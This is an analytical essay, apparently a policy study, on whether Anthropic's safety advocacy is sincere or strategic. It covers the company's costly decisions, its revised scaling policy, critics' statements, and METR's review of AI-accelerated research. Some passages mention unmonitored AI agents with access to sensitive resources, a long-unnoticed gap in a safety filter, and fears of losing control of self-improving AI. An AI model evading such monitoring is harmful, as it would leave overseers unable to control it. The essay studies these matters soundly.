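Hughes (2025) noted at the time, in *Anthropic to Stop Selling AI Services to China-Owned Groups*, that the company expected to lose some of this business to rivals. The only figure for the cost, "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, comes from an Anthropic executive who spoke to the Financial Times. If that means $100 million to $300 million a year, it would be about 2 to 7 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who had worked for international firms in China, thought the immediate effect might be modest. He said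 in RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* that American AI companies already faced barriers in that market and that many Chinese groups were choosing local models anyway.

In its announcement, Anthropic also gave a commercial reason for the ban, warning that these customers could use Claude to improve their own models through distillation and then compete with American companies. A business that cared only about profit might well give up a few percent of its revenue to stop rivals from copying its main product. If Anthropic also hoped for goodwill from the White House, it got little, since Sacks attacked the company less than six weeks later. The ban is consistent with sincere concern about China's government, but a company with that concern is probably not much more likely to impose such a ban than one that cares only about profit.

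#### The Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose is the strongest evidence among the four costly actions. Hegseth had warned Amodei of the consequences, and Amodei refused the day before the deadline. A company acting strategically would very rarely choose to be labeled a supply-chain risk by its own government, especially when OpenAI was ready to make a deal within hours.

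Anthropic's estimate that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 deserves less weight, because the company made it while trying to persuade judges that it was suffering harm. Anthropic then took in $33.3 billion in the first nine months of the year, so growth hides any loss of that size. But the relevant evidence of motive is the loss Anthropic could reasonably have expected on February 26, which was large. The refusal is only indirect evidence of why Anthropic wants rules for other AI companies, because it concerned weapons and surveillance.

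#### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page report on Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, explains that the company judged the model too good at cyberattacks for a broad release. Anthropic gave selected technology partners access through Project Glasswing so that they could fix software weaknesses before attackers had a similar model.

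*Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (Askayo, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's count, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. The danger was therefore probably real, which weakens the criticism that the warnings are empty. But this is only weak evidence of sincerity, because a strategic company would also hesitate to sell a product that might help criminals break into a bank, since it could face lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of nervous customers.

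The restriction also had obvious benefits for Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, thought the unusual stance could benefit Anthropic in the long run. A security expert quoted in Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026) called the warnings hype meant to help Anthropic corner the market. That would be hard to do with a model most people can't buy, but the publicity may have helped sell other versions of Claude.

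OpenAI had set a precedent in 2019, when Amodei worked there. It withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 over fears of misuse, drew worldwide attention, and released the full model nine months later.

Restricting Mythos Preview probably cost Anthropic little. Its revenue more than doubled that quarter. By the summer it was also renting computing power at short notice, so it may not have had enough in April to serve Mythos widely anyway. The restriction is better evidence about the model than about the company's motives.

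### Costs that Anthropic didn't choose

A cost is evidence of motive only if the company expected it. In Spence's model, applicants know what education will cost when they choose it, even if they don't think of themselves as sending a signal. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* makes the related point that some AI signals are unintentional, and that companies may think about costs differently from governments.

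The government's order of June 12, which led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, is the clearest example. Critics accused the company of bringing the order on itself. They could cite a Financial Times analysis, republished in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). It found that about 5 in every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Amodei that year were about risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman.

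If the warnings did provoke the order, the withdrawal would count as a sacrifice Anthropic made for honesty only if the company saw it coming. David Linthicum, a technology analyst quoted by Fortune (2026), said that anyone betting on these companies should have expected the government to step in. He may be right, but expecting some kind of intervention is different from expecting to lose two products overnight. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* rightly distinguishes this forced suspension from a pause that a company chooses.

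Anthropic's later warnings are better evidence about its motives. After June 12 it knew that frightening officials could get its best models taken off the market, and Amodei still published his September essay on slowing the frontier. He had reason to expect a better result this time, since he was asking for rules that would also bind his competitors, but he must have known that such warnings were risky for Anthropic.

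### When a sacrifice is an investment

Spence deliberately left reputation out of his model by assuming that each applicant appears in the market too rarely to build one. Anthropic sells to the same customers and lobbies the same officials year after year, so it can lose money on one decision and earn it back later through a reputation for being careful. The company has told investors that this reputation is valuable. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the risks listed in its share filing include damage to Amodei's personal reputation.

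Two unrelated sacrifices, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would together turn even odds into 9 to 1. But if both could be part of one plan to look trustworthy, the second adds much less evidence, because a company following that plan would probably do both.

If critics explain every loss as an investment in reputation, the strategic theory becomes impossible to refute. It can explain a loss only if the company could plausibly have expected a return. Giving up a few percent of revenue to look responsible is an ordinary business decision, but inviting a ban from the Pentagon was a very risky way to impress corporate customers, and it alarmed many of them.

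False alarms can also damage a reputation. Leicht argues in *Anthropic Against Itself* that frontier developers have "some incentive against crying wolf." This incentive makes their warnings a bit more credible, though it is weak when nobody can check a warning for years.

Growth has also made Anthropic's older sacrifices look smaller. According to Mowshowitz, the company had about $131 billion on hand when it filed to sell shares, so a $200 million loss would now be less than 0.2 percent of that. A new sacrifice would need to be far larger to be as strong evidence of motive as losing $200 million was in 2022.

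### Reversals and missing cases

Defenders naturally cite the actions that make Anthropic look good, which can be misleading. In the example with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, a sincere company declines to make the sacrifice 40 percent of the time and a strategic one 80 percent, so each failure to act has a likelihood ratio of 0.5. Suppose a company had four separate chances and took two. An observer who heard only about those two would put the probability of sincerity at 90 percent, but one who knew about all four would put it at 69 percent.

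A fair list for Anthropic would include its decision to seek Gulf investment in 2025, the weak bill it showed Congress in 2026, and its removal, in February 2026, of a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic also wrote in *Core views* that it generally didn't publish work on making models more capable because it did not wish to speed up progress, but within three years it was competing to sell the most capable models in the world.

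A sincere company might do any of these things. It could conclude that a pause by one developer would achieve nothing if the others carried on, which is roughly how Anthropic explains its position. But a company that keeps promises while they require little sacrifice and drops them when they require more behaves as the strategic theory predicts. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* bases this argument on the timing. The promise to pause was in force when investors valued the company at $183 billion, and Anthropic had dropped it by the time they valued the company at $380 billion.

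Dropping the promise also changes its value as a signal. CSET defines a promise as costly if the company suffers for backing down. Anthropic's valuation more than doubled in the three months after it backed down, so any harm was too small for outsiders to notice. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. If she is right that safety was mainly marketing, it is a little surprising that dropping some of it did so little visible harm to sales.

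*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* also notes that the company's June paper on self-improving AI came three days after it announced plans to go public. Its author admits that intentions are "the one thing a timeline cannot show you." A timeline cannot prove a motive, but it can make one more or less likely. The dropped promise is stronger evidence than the three-day gap, which changes the odds very little because a sincere company also has to publish its papers at some point and going public takes months.

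The record makes it unlikely that Anthropic's concern for safety is purely an act. The refusal in February 2026 is hard to explain as an act, and so, to a lesser extent, is the secret delay of 2022. But the reversals are hard to reconcile with a company that would accept any loss for safety. The evidence best fits people who believe their warnings and will accept some losses to act on them, but won't give up their place at the frontier.

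### Sincere support for a bad rule

Even strong evidence of sincerity would not settle the argument about regulation, because a sincere company can misjudge a danger or ask for a rule that does nothing about it.

Spence's example shows that an honest signal can leave the people who send it worse off. Suppose half the applicants belong to each group. If nobody could use education as a signal, the employer would pay everyone the average value of 1.5. With the signal, the weaker applicants get 1 and the stronger ones get 1.25 after subtracting the cost of their education. Both groups are worse off, even though the employer can now tell them apart.

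Anthropic's sacrifices could likewise be genuine and still lead lawmakers to trust the company too much. They might accept its view of which tests work or how high a threshold should be because it had shown that it meant well, but a well-meaning company can be wrong about these technical questions. To decide whether Illinois should keep its yearly audits, legislators need to know whether the auditors find problems that developers missed and what the audits cost smaller companies, and Amodei's answer to Hegseth isn't evidence about either.

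## The opposite criticism from safety advocates

Sacks thinks Anthropic wants too much regulation. Many others, who fear AI as much as Amodei does, think the company does too little to restrain the technology or itself. For most of Anthropic's history, these people were its allies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the "most likely company to get everyone killed."

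### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required Anthropic to have stricter safeguards ready if a model crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level. It described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, because the models that would need them were still several generations away.

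The promise to pause followed from these conditions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Under the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures fell behind.

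Version 3.0, of February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic (2026) now lists separately the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever other companies do and those it thinks would manage the risks adequately if the whole industry adopted them. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It does not treat the roadmap's goals as hard commitments, but it publicly grades its progress toward them. It must publish a risk report every three to six months, and outside experts must review the report in certain circumstances. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by July 8.

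Anthropic's first reason for the change was that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials also gave ambiguous results, and by the time they ended, stronger models were available.

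Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and that no company could meet the highest standards alone. It cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible." Anthropic could have nominally kept its promise by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," Semafor reported.

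The argument from ambiguous tests is not very persuasive, because a company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous could reasonably wait until it can. Anthropic's partial answer is that it applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases. The argument about impossible standards is more persuasive, because if no company can reach the required security, a promise to pause until it does could mean halting frontier development indefinitely. But such a promise is only useful if the company keeps it when stopping is expensive.

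Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now think safety promises from AI companies are worthless. "Broke" may be too strong, since Anthropic rewrote the policy before reaching the higher levels and says it always meant to keep revising it. An employee who joined because of those commitments would still have a fair complaint.

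Restoring the pause would not satisfy Khlaaf. In an article on the AI Now Institute's website, she argues that since its first safety policy, Anthropic has focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from current systems, such as ordinary chatbot errors. The article mentions fraud schemes and the theft of Mexican government data among the ways people have misused Claude.

### The statement before the share offering

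On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signers conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." They say Anthropic is racing to build self-improving AI first, despite its own warnings that people could lose control of such systems or use them to gain too much power. They also accuse the company of using its safety branding to attract investors and employees while it weakened its pledges and lobbied for "self-serving regulation."

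*Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reported about 430 signatories by the next evening, and *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported more than 1,000 by November 24. The signatories include Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, also signed, as did the Nobel economist Oliver Hart and three Fields Medal winners. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, said members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything," according to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026).

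The signers probably disagree about what "self-serving regulation" means. An accelerationist could take it to mean strict laws that shut out competitors, and a safety advocate could take it to mean mild laws that leave Anthropic free to race. The long list of signers therefore shows that many informed people distrust Anthropic, but not that they agree on what the company has done. Some signers also have commercial interests in the dispute. Hugging Face hosts open models, and Igor Babuschkin helped found xAI and now runs another AI company.

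CAIS was more specific in its own announcement. It made three charges, according to Constantin:

- **Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as a core advantage.** Anthropic's business plan does depend heavily on AI that improves AI. The company's reply is its founding bet.
- **It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.** This is true, and Anthropic says so openly. It disputes only whether the old commitments would have made anyone safer.
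- **It lobbied to weaken safety bills.** This is a fair description of several amendments Anthropic requested to SB 1047, but it leaves out the company's later support for yearly audits in Illinois.

An Anthropic spokesperson gave a more general defence to Nolan, who was writing an article on the company's split with the safety movement. The spokesperson said Anthropic remained true to its vision and had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially. This explains the strategy but doesn't address whether Anthropic weakened a pledge or a bill.

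### Resignations and Bengio's advice

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). He feared that AI could cause human extinction, and his post helped set off a surge of public attention to the risk (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #81*, 2026). Workers at several major AI companies had resigned with similar warnings (AFP, 2026). On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon joined more than 100 people protesting outside its headquarters for a ban on self-improving AI.

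Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had sometimes struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, reports that Anthropic used to put non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements, and backed off only after the public criticised OpenAI for a similar practice. If so, the clauses may explain why earlier departures produced fewer public warnings, and the silence of people who signed them doesn't show they were satisfied.

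Sacrifices are a test of sincerity for Anthropic's critics as well as for Anthropic. Coxon gave up a job at a leading AI company, which is good evidence that he believes what he says, but not that he is right about the danger.

A month later Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible, published a letter to researchers at the leading companies. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), he wrote that safety work inside these companies does not slow a dangerous race enough, and sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to ship. He admitted that he had spent years playing down the risks himself so he could keep doing research he loved.

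Bengio described two beliefs that keep the race going. One is that the United States must build self-improving AI before China does. The other is that each American company must get there first because it alone would use the technology morally. He rejected both, arguing that no country or company is ready to build such AI safely. If he is right, who wins matters much less, and the case for staying at the frontier is much weaker.

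He conceded that employees have far more information and resources for changing things than the public does. LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany, and he told his readers that it lacked people like them. He was therefore recruiting them as well as advising them, though that doesn't refute his argument.

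An obvious objection is that if the most worried researchers leave, less worried ones will train the next model. This assumes that the worried researchers have some influence while they stay. In a passage Bengio quotes, Coxon described to Time an atmosphere of "almost resignation," in which people accepted the race and concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible. If many of his former colleagues feel that way, they restrain the company less than Anthropic's defenders suppose. But Coxon is only one witness, and he had already decided to leave.

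### Does a careful competitor speed everyone up?

Even a careful company can make AI more dangerous if its success causes less careful companies to hurry. This has probably happened with Anthropic at least once, when Altman rushed to release ChatGPT after hearing rumours of the unreleased Claude. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which companies loosen their safety commitments to keep up, which speeds up development and gives them more reason to loosen those commitments again.

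Anthropic's idea of a race to the top predicts that caution will spread instead. Some evidence supports this too. Within a few months of Anthropic's first scaling policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and California and New York now require large developers to publish such frameworks. But companies can also copy a retreat from safety commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported in July that the problem was industry-wide. Max Tegmark, who signed the CAIS statement, told Axios that companies that had once broadly prohibited military work were now pursuing it. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's February revision caused any of these changes.

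Some invented numbers show what the disagreement is about. Suppose that without Anthropic, whichever company led the race would have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose Anthropic would reduce that chance to 10 percent if it led, and that it has a 40 percent chance of leading. The overall risk with Anthropic in the race is then

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%

so the world is safer with the company than without it. Now suppose that Anthropic's presence makes everyone hurry, and that this raises each company's risk by a quarter:

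0.4 × 12.5% + 0.6 × 25% = 20%

If Anthropic speeds up its competitors enough to cancel its benefit to safety, speeding them up any further would make the world more dangerous. If its example also made them more careful, it could speed them up somewhat more before doing net harm. Anthropic and its critics make different guesses about how large these effects are, and no one has measured them.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

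There is better evidence on how fast Anthropic itself is moving. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that between August and October 2026, METR studied the test scores of Anthropic's unreleased models and the company's internal training data and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

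*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. METR's main benchmark analysis gave about 1.9, and other assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica adds that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to help from AI. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR put little weight on that.

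METR's findings support the first half of the racing argument. Anthropic is using AI to speed up its AI development while warning about AI building AI, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. The findings don't show how much Anthropic's speed makes OpenAI or Google hurry.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. A company would want to keep such details secret whether it was worried about a race or protecting its trade secrets. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

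METR also reviewed Anthropic's public risk report from August, which said that AI was speeding up the company's research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. Using numbers from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was defensible, but it understated how close Anthropic's estimate was to two.

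The line mattered because Anthropic's policy had an early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the same part of Anthropic's February risk report and found its conclusion inadequately supported, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small, poorly framed staff survey.

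### The case for staying at the frontier

Anthropic's defenders can point out that critics got much of their evidence from Anthropic, which would have had good reason to withhold it if it cared only about looking safe. Its August risk report disclosed a gap in one of its safety filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other lapses, including a case in which unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources.

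METR's work also shows a kind of influence that requires being at the frontier. METR could study the acceleration only because a leading developer let it in. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff now had access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports and may require only narrow redactions. This is an improvement on the November assessment, where it could redact anything that wasn't already public. No American law yet requires Anthropic to keep this arrangement, so the evaluators depend on its goodwill.

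Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, less careful competitors would take the lead. That could happen quickly, since Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the spring of 2026 and was struggling against it by the summer. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow development by itself without regulation. The argument is convincing if competitors would keep going at full speed. If they are hurrying partly because of Anthropic, Anthropic would lose its lead by pausing, but the pause could also slow the others a little.

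Anthropic could also slow down without stopping. It has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait before using a much more capable model to help build later ones, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. The difference roughly shows how far the caution Anthropic will adopt on its own falls short of what it thinks is needed.

### Where Sacks and the safety advocates part

Sacks and the safety advocates both accuse Anthropic of putting itself first. If Sacks is right, Anthropic will push for strict rules, whereas the advocates' criticism implies that it will push for mild ones that let it keep racing. Sacks also thinks Anthropic exaggerates the danger of AI, while the advocates think it plays the danger down when the truth would be inconvenient.

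| Fact | Sacks's charge | The advocates' charge |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for less enforcement in SB 1047 | Counts against | Supports |
| Backed audits in Illinois and stricter testing in Massachusetts | Supports | Counts against |
| Dropped the promise to pause | Little bearing | Supports |
| Understated its acceleration in August | Counts against | Supports |
| Showed Congress a weak draft bill | Counts against | Supports |
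| Campaigned for chip controls | Supports | Little bearing |

The August risk report is especially hard for Sacks's theory to explain. Anthropic had a truthful and alarming number but described it in more reassuring terms, which a company trying to frighten lawmakers would have had little reason to do. Amodei warned publicly about the same acceleration a month later, so Anthropic wasn't hiding it altogether. But his warning was in an essay, which doesn't commit the company to anything, whereas crossing a threshold in a formal risk report could oblige it to act. The advocates' theory explains that difference better than Sacks's does.

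The advocates' criticism fits Massachusetts less well. If Anthropic had wanted only mild rules, it could have joined OpenAI in backing the version of the bill without independent testing.

Criticism from both sides doesn't show that Anthropic has struck the right balance. Sacks could be entirely wrong and the advocates right, or the other way round. Each could also be right about a different policy, since a company might want tight limits on Chinese developers and loose ones on itself.

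The compulsory waiting period in Amodei's November essay is a problem for both theories, because it would slow the research that METR found was speeding up. Sacks could answer that making everyone wait would protect whichever company was ahead. The advocates could answer that Anthropic loses nothing by the proposal until Congress takes it seriously, and that the company left pacing out of the bill it circulated.

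## Why Anthropic rather than OpenAI or Google

In 2023 OpenAI asked Congress for stricter regulation than Anthropic did. If critics' only objection was that big developers sought rules newcomers couldn't meet, OpenAI should have been their first target. That October LeCun accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of lobbying for regulatory capture. Two years later Sacks made the same accusation against Anthropic alone.

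### What each company wanted

Altman told a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023, that he would create a federal agency to grant and revoke licences for AI development "above a certain scale of capabilities," according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) wrote more cautiously that the government should consider a combination of licensing or registration requirements. Within a week OpenAI also proposed an international authority that could inspect the most powerful systems and restrict their use, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

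OpenAI put the idea in writing again in June, in response to a Commerce Department agency's request for advice on AI accountability. Its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) suggested that a developer might need a licence merely to create a model likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe. It compared this to licensing in air travel and banking, and added that the government could also license computing providers.

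Google told the same agency that it preferred a "hub-and-spoke approach" to a "Department of AI," according to Newsio (2023). Under Google's approach, a central body would advise the regulators that already oversaw banks, hospitals and other industries. Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'* reported that Microsoft sided with OpenAI.

Anthropic's *Charting a path to AI accountability* took a position between the two. Anthropic wanted developers to register large training runs confidentially with their government and to let outside red teams test advanced models before release. It didn't ask for licences, but it wanted developers to halt deployment of any model that crossed a risk threshold without adequate safeguards. It also asked regulators to clarify how far antitrust law lets companies cooperate on safety, three years before Amodei's essays on pacing made such cooperation a public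 controversy.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals in 2023 | Registration of large training runs, compulsory outside testing | Licences for the most capable models | Existing agencies, with central advice |
| SB 1047 (2024) | Asked for changes, then gave cautious support | Opposed | Opposed |
| SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed it before it passed | Praised it only afterwards | No endorsement before it passed |
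| State-law moratorium (2025) | Opposed | Had asked for federal relief from state AI laws | Had asked for federal law to override state frontier rules |
| Public warnings | Signed the 2023 extinction statement; has warned often since | Signed it; warned less until late 2026 | Signed it; warns less often |
| Relations with Trump's White House in 2025 | Amodei had backed Harris and stayed away from its tech events | Altman launched a data-centre project there beside Trump | Had given $1 million to the inauguration |

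By October 2025 Anthropic stood out from OpenAI and Google both for supporting state rules and for its poor relations with the White House, so comparing the companies isn't enough to show which of the two drew the attack.

### How OpenAI changed its mind

OpenAI had supported AI regulation, but it opposed California's SB 1047. OpenAI (2024) stated its opposition in a letter to Wiener on August 21, 2024, the same day Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI repeated its support for federal rules, and its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, argued that only a clear federal framework would keep America ahead of China. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill," according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

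Altman had asked for a national agency in 2023, and someone who wants one national regulator can reasonably object to a state bill. But in March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. That May, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a company releases powerful AI would be "disastrous." He had dropped the substance of his 2023 proposal. OpenAI's president soon became a leading donor to the campaign against state regulation.

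OpenAI then returned partway to its earlier position. In April 2026 it published a policy paper calling for new taxes and bigger safety nets, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026). It endorsed Illinois's audits, but in Massachusetts it supported only the milder bill. Altman revived the idea of an international standards body, this time led by the United States. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report that on November 30 he and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which would require developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

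A cynic could say that OpenAI wanted licences when it was far ahead, lost interest as competitors caught up, and supported regulation again once the public was frightened. A friendlier account is that Altman adjusted to a new president in 2025 and to alarming incidents in 2026, including one that OpenAI's own models caused. There is little evidence for either account beyond the timing. OpenAI had asked for licensing, the rule closest to an entry barrier, but had stopped asking by the time Sacks wrote his post, so he had less reason to attack the company.

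### Party politics

Amodei's support for Harris and his "feudal warlord" remark gave Trump's advisers a personal reason to dislike Anthropic. The company also employed several former Biden officials, including Tarun Chhabra, who had handled technology policy at the National Security Council. Some critics treat such ties as evidence of a paid influence campaign. *The Federal AI Moat*, from the hostile newsletter dossier.today, complained that one of the two people who wrote a *New York Times* article recommending mandatory audits was taking Anthropic's money. Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI, wrote the article with Dean Ball, who had advised Trump. A paid author has a conflict of interest, but an article by former advisers to both presidents is odd evidence of a partisan scheme.

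Altman's history suggests that past opposition to Trump didn't matter much by itself. In 2016 he compared Trump's methods to Hitler's and called him an unprecedented threat to America. In January 2025 he wrote that watching the president more carefully had changed his perspective. Amodei announced no similar change of mind and kept disagreeing about chips and state laws. Axios observed in October 2025 that he was also noticeably absent from White House technology events, which left OpenAI without competition from him there.

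The timing also counts against a purely partisan explanation. Amodei had backed Harris a year before Sacks's post, but the post came about two weeks after SB 53 became law and one day after Clark published his essay. Lee thought the administration's frustration had been building for months by then. Anthropic's politics probably made officials more willing to attack it, and its policy work prompted the attack.

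Good relations may also have won OpenAI gentler treatment in June 2026. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models by formal order, whereas the government asked OpenAI to limit its own release. In July a British agency said that OpenAI's latest model probably had weaknesses similar to those that led to the restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Fortune. If the models were equally risky, good relations are a plausible reason for the difference. But Anthropic's model came first, and officials may have learned from restricting it that a request would be enough.

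### Effective altruism and Open Philanthropy

Anthropic has close links to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Many effective altruists consider AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity. Anthropic's early investors included Jaan Tallinn, a Skype founder who funds research on extinction risks, and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of the grants from Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei and joined Anthropic in 2025.

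Krishnan's "AI safety industrial complex" is largely this network, so Anthropic's links to it help explain why he saw the company and the safety groups as one lobby. But Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board for several years. OpenAI's ties weakened after its board briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023. Two of the directors who voted to remove him had connections to the movement.

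The philanthropic ties are poor evidence for a commercial plot. Moskovitz could profit from Anthropic's success, but his foundation was funding work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed, so its concern didn't originate with the company. The ties fit Krishnan's ideological explanation better than Sacks's original charge, and they don't show whether the movement is right about the danger.

### Was Anthropic simply an easier target?

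Anthropic was younger than its rivals and had fewer friends in Washington. This could explain why Sacks didn't pick a fight with Google, which was spending more than $3 million a quarter on lobbying in 2025. It doesn't explain why he spared OpenAI, whose lobbying budget was about as small as Anthropic's. But OpenAI had access. Altman had, for example, announced a huge data-centre project at the White House on Trump's second day in office.

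Weakness is an even poorer explanation for the attacks on Anthropic after the spring of 2026, because they continued even though investors then valued it above OpenAI and it was the bigger lobbyist of the two. Anthropic also warned far more often than OpenAI, according to a Financial Times word count, so anyone looking for alarming quotations would have found Anthropic's first.

### What the accusers stood to gain

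Axios asked in October 2025 whether Sacks was being a hypocrite, since he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy technology firms. Sacks co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. Federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their finances. The White House gave Sacks ethics waivers for cryptocurrency and AI, on the grounds that he had sold or was selling most of his assets in those fields and that the rest were too minor to compromise his work.

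The *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that Sacks still held 708 technology investments, directly or through Craft, and that at least 449 of them were in companies with ties to AI. He dismissed the article as a "nothing burger." His spokeswoman said that he had followed the ethics rules and that government service had cost him money.

Andreessen Horowitz has stakes in OpenAI, xAI, the French developer Mistral and many small start-ups. When accused of self-interest, its founders openly acknowledge that they lobby for what they call Little Tech. They argue that the law should punish harmful uses of AI instead of regulating its development. The firm's holdings give it conflicting interests, because a barrier to entry would hurt most of the start-ups but could make its OpenAI stake more valuable.

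These interests deserve the same treatment as Anthropic's. Somebody with Sacks's investments would probably oppose strict rules whether he cared about innovation or only about his returns, so his opposition is weak evidence of his motive. Selling assets to take the job is some evidence of public spirit, though he also had to do it to get a powerful position. If a financial interest were enough to discredit an argument, it would discredit everyone's arguments in this dispute, including Nvidia's, LeCun's and Hoffman's.

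One important difference is that Sacks held public office, so the question of capture applies to him as an official as well as a critic. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws gave him a role in identifying which laws to challenge. An official who helps remove rules on an industry he has invested in fits a recognisable pattern of corrosive capture. The charge would still have to pass Carpenter and Moss's test, and nobody has shown that his holdings influenced him.

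Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, is harder for Anthropic to dismiss as a self-interested critic because he has invested in it. In September 2026 he warned that fear-driven rules promoted by Anthropic and OpenAI could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control*. He said he was still proud to back Anthropic. An oligopoly that included Anthropic would presumably make him richer, although he also invests in start-ups that it might hurt.

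### Quieter influence

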